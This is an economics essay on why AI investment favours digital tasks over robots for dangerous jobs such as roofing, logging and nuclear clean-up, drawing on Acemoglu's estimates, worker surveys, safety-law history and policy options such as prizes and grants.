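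A robot's effect on safety seems to depend on what work it leaves for people. A welding robot does the whole weld, while a warehouse robot replaces only the walking and leaves workers picking items, at a pace the employer can then raise.

### Bombs, reactors and the seabed

Bomb-disposal robots are a poor investment by almost every commercial measure, because each bomb is different, the site could be any street, and the robot is in storage most of the time. Armies bought them anyway because they don't need a robot to make a profit, and losing a bomb-disposal technician means losing a life and years of training. The British Army developed the tracked Wheelbarrow robot in 1972 to deal with car bombs in Northern Ireland, and the United States bought several thousand small robots for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

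These machines also don't depend on robot skill, because a person steers them from a safe distance. Most demolition robots work the same way, breaking up concrete while the operator stands well away from falling debris.

Radiation limits raise the labour cost of dangerous nuclear work. The usual limit for a radiation worker in the European Union is 20 millisieverts a year. If workers in one part of a plant receive 10 millisieverts an hour, each reaches the limit in two hours, and a job of 1,000 hours needs 500 people. A robot that works at a tenth of human speed could still be cheaper. Governments and electricity companies usually pay for such robots.

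Progress can still be very slow. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, the owner used a remotely operated device to retrieve its first sample of melted fuel in November 2024. The sample weighed less than a gram, and an estimated 880 tonnes remain.

Offshore oil companies use remotely operated underwater vehicles to inspect pipelines and turn valves on the seabed. Much of this work is deeper than divers can practically go, so the companies couldn't compare the price of a machine with a diver's wages. So few people do these dangerous jobs that injury rates can't be used to estimate how many lives the robots have saved, but the benefit is fairly obvious in bomb disposal, where an explosion may destroy a robot instead of killing a person.

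### Roofs, forests and fishing boats

The table compares these cases with three of the deadliest occupations. The entries are rough judgements about typical work.

| Work | Closed or mapped site | Large buyer | Machine busy most of the year | Repeated motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine haulage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Factory work | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
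| Nuclear clean-up | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bomb disposal | No | Yes | No | No |
| Roofing | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Logging | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |
| Fishing | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |

The most common condition among the successes is a large buyer. A company with hundreds of trucks can pay engineers to adapt its roads and can accept lower production while they get the system working. It can also survive a failed attempt, which a roofing contractor with five employees might not. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that some mines needed several attempts with automated loaders.

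Large buyers have automated dangerous work for two reasons. Mining companies and carmakers did it because the machines saved more money than they cost, mostly on sites the companies could rearrange. Armies and nuclear operators did it because they couldn't accept the danger or weren't allowed to. China's mines have automated for both reasons. Roofers wouldn't use a robot steadily enough to make it profitable, and roofing has no buyer that would pay for safety alone.

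Logging is closer to the successful cases of automation than its death rate suggests. Most American loggers already operate machines. Loggers still use chainsaws mainly on steep ground and among very large trees, where heavy machines can't work. Driverless machines would be poorly suited to those places too.

Fishing has some large companies, and machines already haul many of the nets. But fishers often die because the boat sinks or they fall overboard, so automating a task on deck saves a life only if someone can then stay ashore. A boat with no crew would need a machine that could mend torn nets and clear jammed gear in a storm, far from anyone who could help.

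## Whether the market misdirects AI, and what could redirect it

Investors aren't necessarily making a mistake by putting most AI money into digital work. If a machine for roofers would cost more than it is worth, even counting the injuries it would prevent, they are right not to fund it. Anyone who calls the pattern a market failure has to identify a benefit or harm that investors ignore and show that it is large enough to change which projects are worth funding.

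### Acemoglu's five sources of misdirected invention

Acemoglu thinks that markets are the best place to try out new methods, but he gives five reasons why they can steer inventors toward the wrong ones:

1. Some technologies cause harm that neither the buyer nor the seller pays for, such as carbon emissions.
2. Inventors favour products with high markups, meaning those that sell for far more than they cost to make.
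3. Researchers pursue whatever their field admires. In AI, he suggests, that is matching human performance.
4. Society may care about who gains and who loses from a technology, while the market doesn't.
5. Companies may all settle on one approach and stay with it too long.

He quantifies only unpriced harms and markups, because officials can measure these without guessing which technology will succeed. The table shows his main estimates.

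| Choice of technology | What distorts it | Socially best ratio of the first to the second, compared with the market's | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation or other industrial technology | Wages that replaced workers lose | 18% lower | About 1% of consumption |
| The same, on a cautious assumption | Half as much lost pay | 9% lower | 0.2% of consumption |
| Curing or preventing disease | Higher markups on cures | 57% lower | About 6% of health-care consumption |
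| Fossil-fuel or clean car technology | Carbon damage within the United States | 56% lower | About 3% of consumption |

For automation, the unpriced harm is lost pay. People who lose a job typically earn about 15% less afterward, and Acemoglu treats the difference as a rent, or pay above what their time is worth elsewhere. An employer who automates the job saves the rent and the worker loses it, so the economy as a whole gains nothing from that part of the saving. Combining the 15% loss with an estimate of how many jobs robots displace gives an unpriced harm, τ, of 0.07.

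The best ratio of automation to other technology, as a share of the market's ratio, is then

(1 − τ)^[σ/(1 − δσ)]

where σ measures how easily one technology can substitute for the other and δ measures path dependence. Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, which makes the exponent about 2.8 and the result 0.82. A harm of 7% therefore becomes a distortion of 18%, because inventors respond strongly to profit and then build on one another's work. With the same 7% harm, other versions of the estimate put the distortion anywhere from 21% to 66%, and he describes all of these figures as suggestive.

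These estimates don't compare digital with physical work, and they leave out injuries. Acemoglu's automation patents include industrial robots, so his result implies that companies develop too many machines that replace people, in factories as well as offices.

### What the five sources imply for dangerous work

Acemoglu doesn't apply his framework to dangerous jobs, so what follows is inference. Like lost pay, danger that employers don't pay for is an unpriced harm, but it has the opposite effect, making a machine that replaces a roofer worth more to society than to the contractor.

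The two harms can be compared using the earlier example of a job as deadly as roofing. Full safety there was worth about 8% of labour costs, and employers were assumed to pay a quarter of that, which leaves 6% unpriced. If replaced workers lose 15% of their pay, their loss is larger than the unpriced risk, so the contractor still has too much reason to automate. For tree fallers, the risk of death alone is worth about 26% of pay. On the same assumption, almost 20% is unpriced, so their employers have too little reason to automate. Many people in dangerous jobs probably earn smaller rents than the average worker, because they are poorly paid and have no union, which would strengthen the case for replacing them.

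The case is much clearer for a machine that protects workers and keeps them employed, such as a harvester with an enclosed cab, because no job losses offset the safety benefits that the market doesn't price.

Even so, unpriced danger explains only a small part of the imbalance in AI investment. Deaths and injuries at work cost a little under 2% of American wages, and occupational disease might add 3% to 8%. If employers paid for none of this, the unpriced harm would be about 5% to 10% of wages. Counting the avoided harm as a benefit of physical technology in Acemoglu's formula raises physical technology relative to digital technology by 15% to 30%. The share of private AI investment that goes to robots, vehicles and drones would rise from 5.0% to about 6%. This is only an illustration, because his values for σ and δ come from a choice between other technologies, but they would have to be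 very wrong to change the conclusion.

Markups could matter more. In health care, Acemoglu estimates that companies focused on cures charge 170% above cost, compared with 46% for those focused on prevention. One melanoma drug went on sale at $120,000 for a course that extends life by about four months. Software may likewise have higher markups than robots, because another copy costs almost nothing to make, while every robot needs motors and metal. The advantage is smaller for AI agents, which use a lot of computing each time they work. Acemoglu assumes equal markups in his automation estimate, so the 18% doesn't include any difference in markups.

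The effect of prestige is harder to judge. If AI researchers admire machines that match people, they have more reason to build humanoid robots, as well as chatbots, than to work on a sensor that warns a crew about an unstable trench.

Distribution matters most in poor countries. Acemoglu cites work by Moscona and Sastry, who found that plant breeders concentrate on the pests of rich countries. They estimate that world farm output could be about 58% higher if breeders targeted conditions in poorer countries better. Farm robots designed for large American fields could also be poorly suited to farms in those countries. Coordination is another problem, because a roofing company that paid to record its crews at work would bear the whole cost of creating data that every robot maker could use.

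### The case for digital work first

An economy with a limited number of engineers benefits from starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, because the savings arrive sooner and can pay for harder projects later. Those projects can also become cheaper in the meantime.

The machine in the earlier example cost $500 million to develop, had a one in five chance of success, and would be worth $480 million a year to society as a whole if it worked. Starting now gives an expected gain of $460 million over ten years. If three more years of progress in general AI models would halve the cost and double the chance of success, waiting would give an expected gain of almost $1.1 billion over the same ten years, even after counting the injuries that happen during the wait.

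If progress halved the cost but left the chance of success at one in five, waiting would give only $422 million, slightly less than starting now. An inventor would still wait, because starting now loses an expected $80 million and waiting earns $44 million. Doing digital work first is therefore efficient if progress in general models makes difficult physical tasks achievable, and less so if it only makes attempts cheaper.

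The evidence so far is mixed. A general model has beaten the best specialised robot model at handling objects in simulation, which suggests that some investment in AI for digital tasks already improves physical skills too. But the general model did badly when a task needed precise control of force, which felling a tree also requires.

Acemoglu's estimates give the efficiency argument some support. In the automation data, δσ is about 0.40, well below the value of 1 at which a lead in one technology would keep growing. If the same is true of digital and physical AI, investors should move back to physical work once it offers a better return, though that could take many years.

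Medical research may be an even better reason to put digital work first. About three million Americans die each year. AI that helped scientists prevent one in 600 of those deaths would save as many people as ending fatal injuries at work. Workers who die in accidents are usually younger than patients, so years of life are a fairer measure. If an accident takes 35 years of life and a new treatment adds five, medicine would have to prevent a little over 1% of deaths to save as many years, which seems achievable over a few decades.

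However, this argument doesn't justify every digital investment. Medical and health-care companies received 3.4% of private AI investment in 2025. General models may also help scientists develop cures, but better advertising software won't.

Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement. Developers could test each new general model on outdoor tasks that involve force and wet surfaces, without giving it extra robot data. If scores rose steadily, investment in digital AI would also be helping roofers. Economists could compare neighbouring states after one of them makes injuries more expensive for employers. If companies there bought or invented more machines for dangerous work, such machines would have been held back because employers didn't bear the full cost of injuries. If companies didn't, the obstacles are probably technical.

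### What workers want AI to do

Investors could also be misdirecting AI if they pay for tools that workers don't want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks. A panel of 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do the same tasks. For 46.1% of the 844 tasks, workers were in favour on average, most often because automation would free time for more valuable work.

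The researchers divided the tasks into four zones and used a language model to match them with AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The table shows how the tasks were distributed.

| Zone | Workers want automation | AI can do it | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| Research opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
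| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

Shao and colleagues found that 41.0% of the matches between companies and tasks fall in the red-light and low-priority zones, and they call this a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would have landed there slightly more often. This suggests that investors largely ignore what workers want rather than go against it.

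Workers also disagree widely about the same task. After allowing for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, only about 5% of the variation in their answers came from the task itself. The four zones are therefore less distinct than they look in the table.

The survey can't show what people in dangerous jobs want, because it deliberately covers only work on computers. The researchers started with 18,796 tasks from O*NET. They had a language model judge whether each occupation mainly involved computers, which ruled out roofing and logging, and whether each task could be finished on one. These criteria and two other filters left 2,131 tasks, or 11%.

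Asking roofers and loggers the same questions would be useful, because their answers are hard to predict. In the survey, people were less keen on automation when they enjoyed the task or feared for their jobs. A logger may enjoy working in a forest and have few other ways to earn a living there. Members of the public might readily agree that robots should do dangerous work, but they wouldn't lose their own wages.

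Developers have begun to use this kind of evidence for office work. A benchmark called JobBench now tests AI agents on tasks that professionals want to delegate, according to *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Stanford SALT Lab's project page for the survey.

### AI that makes workers more valuable

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that companies neglect technology that makes people's skills more valuable. They contrast imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through every step, so a mechanic's training loses its value. Another analyses photographs and test results and advises a trained mechanic, who can then handle harder repairs.

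The three economists blame the neglect partly on employers. If workers are paid more than they could earn elsewhere, managers can raise profits by making those workers easier to replace, even if total output falls. AI companies have also built their business models around automation, and many of their researchers regard machines that exceed all human abilities as the highest goal. The economists acknowledge they have no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes to each kind of tool.

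They propose nine policies. Governments would use their spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff, hire more AI experts, and direct research grants and prize competitions toward such tools. Governments would also tax labour and machines more equally, promote competition between technology companies, and give workers more say over AI in their workplace. Finally, they would protect workers' expertise from unauthorised use and loosen occupational licensing.

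The economist Joshua Gans objects that the central idea contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can lower the price of that skill. Education does the same, yet few people would call universal literacy bad for workers. Gans also thinks it is too hard to predict which technologies will help workers. He wants economists to start with something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear link to such a failure.

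His objection to the definition is convincing, but he gives too little weight to the point about rents, which does identify a cost that employers ignore. Dangerous work meets his test more easily because an injury is a specific harm, economists can estimate its cost, and employers often pay only part of it.

Making workers more valuable can also conflict with keeping them safe. Acemoglu and colleagues' clearest example of a helpful technology is one that creates new tasks, such as the modern building networks that gave electricians more specialised work. But electricians die at work at about 1.6 times the average rate, so more work for them can mean more deaths. Similarly, a headset that helped roofers find rotten boards might raise their pay and keep them on the roof for longer, while a machine that replaced them would reduce both their pay and their time on the roof.

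Remote control can avoid the conflict between safety and jobs, because a skilled operator can keep working away from the danger. It suits heavy machinery better than work that depends on touch. The new job may also go to someone else, so a 55-year-old tree faller who can't move to a control room would be safer but lose their wages.

### Has safety law led to inventions?

Higher wages have pushed inventors to develop machines for farms and factories. A law that makes injuries expensive should have a similar effect, but the evidence that it does is weak.

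Workers on American railways used to stand between cars to join them, and many lost fingers, hands or their lives. Automatic couplers and air brakes made the work much safer, and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways to adopt them. However, railways had begun installing air brakes before the law required it. George Westinghouse patented the first air brake in 1869, and railways had put the automatic version on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars by 1880, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*.

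Inventors had also been working on couplers. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* counts more than 900 coupler patents by 1875, over 4,000 by 1887 and about 12,000 by 1930. That is roughly 260 a year in the 12 years to 1887 and 190 a year in the next 43. The law clearly didn't start the search for a better coupler, though the average over the longer period could hide a burst of invention around 1893. The law's main achievement was probably getting railroads to use compatible couplers, since a coupler is of little use unless the next car has one that fits.

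More recent rules may have had a stronger effect on invention. In *The Importance of Taking Technological Innovation Into Account*, Ashford argues from two decades of American regulation that strict health and safety rules usually led companies to innovate. Compliance then cost a fraction of what officials had predicted. The evidence comes from case histories, without a comparison group of similar industries that had no new rule. Many of the innovations were changes to a production process rather than robots.

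Enforcement also matters. *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982) estimated that 10% more inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the main US safety regulator, reduced the rate of lost workdays by only 0.4%. An effect that small would change few inventors' plans.

Coal mining shows how expensive safety can be without new technology. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* studies mines after a disaster elsewhere in their state, when they could expect accidents to cost them more. In the second year, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The lost output was worth about 2.5 times the gain in safety. Two years is too short to invent and install new machinery, so the mines probably became safer mainly by working more slowly. A machine that made them just as safe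 without reducing output would be very valuable to them.

Over a longer period, coal mining became far safer. Accidents killed 260 American coal miners in 1970, when a strict new safety law took effect, and 16 in 2014, according to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency. The law explains part of the decline, but the industry also employed fewer people and moved much of its production to surface mines.

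A newer test is South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which allows courts to punish business owners and senior managers whose neglect of their safety duties leads to deaths or serious injuries. Choi and Hwang's *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* reported that Dongkuk Steel increased its safety staff by 40% and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20% before the law took effect in 2022. In 2025, 202,799 people registered for the national exam in industrial safety, according to Herald Business.

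Companies evidently took the threat seriously, but they responded first by hiring. A safety officer can start next month and helps show a court that the company took precautions. Patent applications for preventing accidents with networked sensors were already increasing. Asia Economy's *IoT-Based Safety Management Technology Patent Applications Increase by 10.8% Yearly* reports that applications at the five largest patent offices rose from 1,348 in 2012 to 3,406 at the end of the period. At 10.8% a year, that increase takes nine years, so it came before the law was in force. The newspaper attributes the increase to a growing market.

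The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Patent Landscape Report* counts about 452,000 safety inventions over 20 years. Technology to detect hazards makes up 35% of them. Systems that predict accidents, often with machine learning, make up only 3%, but filings for them more than tripled between 2018 and 2023. Many of the safety inventions warn or protect a worker who stays in the dangerous place, which is usually much easier than building a robot to do the job.

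Inventors can also respond quickly to a new danger. WIPO found a sharp rise in patents for respiratory protection during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand for masks soared. Safety law could have the same effect if it created a large enough market, but total patent counts can't separate the effect of law from that of demand.

### Liability, public purchasing, prizes and grants

A big advantage of making employers pay more for injuries is that officials don't have to choose a technology. A contractor could respond with a robot, a guardrail or slower work, whichever is cheapest. But even if employers paid the full value of a roofer's risk of death, the robot in the earlier example would not be profitable. Higher penalties also give employers more reason to hide injuries or pass the work to subcontractors.

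Liability for manufacturers can have the opposite effect, because it makes safety machines more expensive to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on product liability and finds that increasing liability can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on the level, and sometimes does little for safety. Finkelstein's study of vaccines included a 1986 reform that protected manufacturers from certain lawsuits. Similar protection for robot makers might bring more machines to market, but someone else would have to compensate the people those machines hurt.

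Governments can also create demand as buyers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a 2009 federal law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Public insurance pays 43% of the country's health spending, which gives the government great influence over hospitals. It would have less influence over roofing companies, because it buys far less roofing.

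Subsidising today's roofing robot would also be a very expensive way to save lives. The robot in the earlier example lost $36,200 a year when used for 1,500 hours. It would prevent at most 0.00037 deaths a year, since it replaces three-quarters of one full-time roofer. Covering its loss would cost about $99 million for each death prevented, over seven times the official value of a statistical life. A city would do better to pay for guardrails, unless its robot purchases helped the manufacturer make later models much cheaper.

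Prizes pay only for results, so they suit problems where nobody knows which approach will work. After the Fukushima accident, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest for robots that could work in a disaster. In the 2015 final, the robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs, among other tasks. A South Korean team won $2 million by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Several other robots fell. The contest advanced research on legged robots, but it didn't produce a machine that disaster crews could routinely use.

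DARPA's earlier races for driverless vehicles had a larger commercial effect. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, later started the Google project that became Waymo. Cars already had a huge market, so investors were willing to keep funding the technology after the prize money ran out. A prize for a tree-felling robot would probably need to come with a promise to buy the winning machine.

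Research grants can pay for things that help every developer but that no single company would fund, such as recordings of dangerous work or a test site with steep, wet roofs. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. A quarter of one year's spending would exceed the $681 million that investors put into robots for hazardous environments in 2025.

Officials may choose projects badly. Acemoglu cites research showing that China's recent industrial policy has not made companies more productive, and that American defence research contracts work better when they leave the choice of project open. Officials running a grant programme could therefore name the danger they want to remove, such as falls from roofs, and let applicants propose anything from a robot to a roof panel that workers assemble on the ground.
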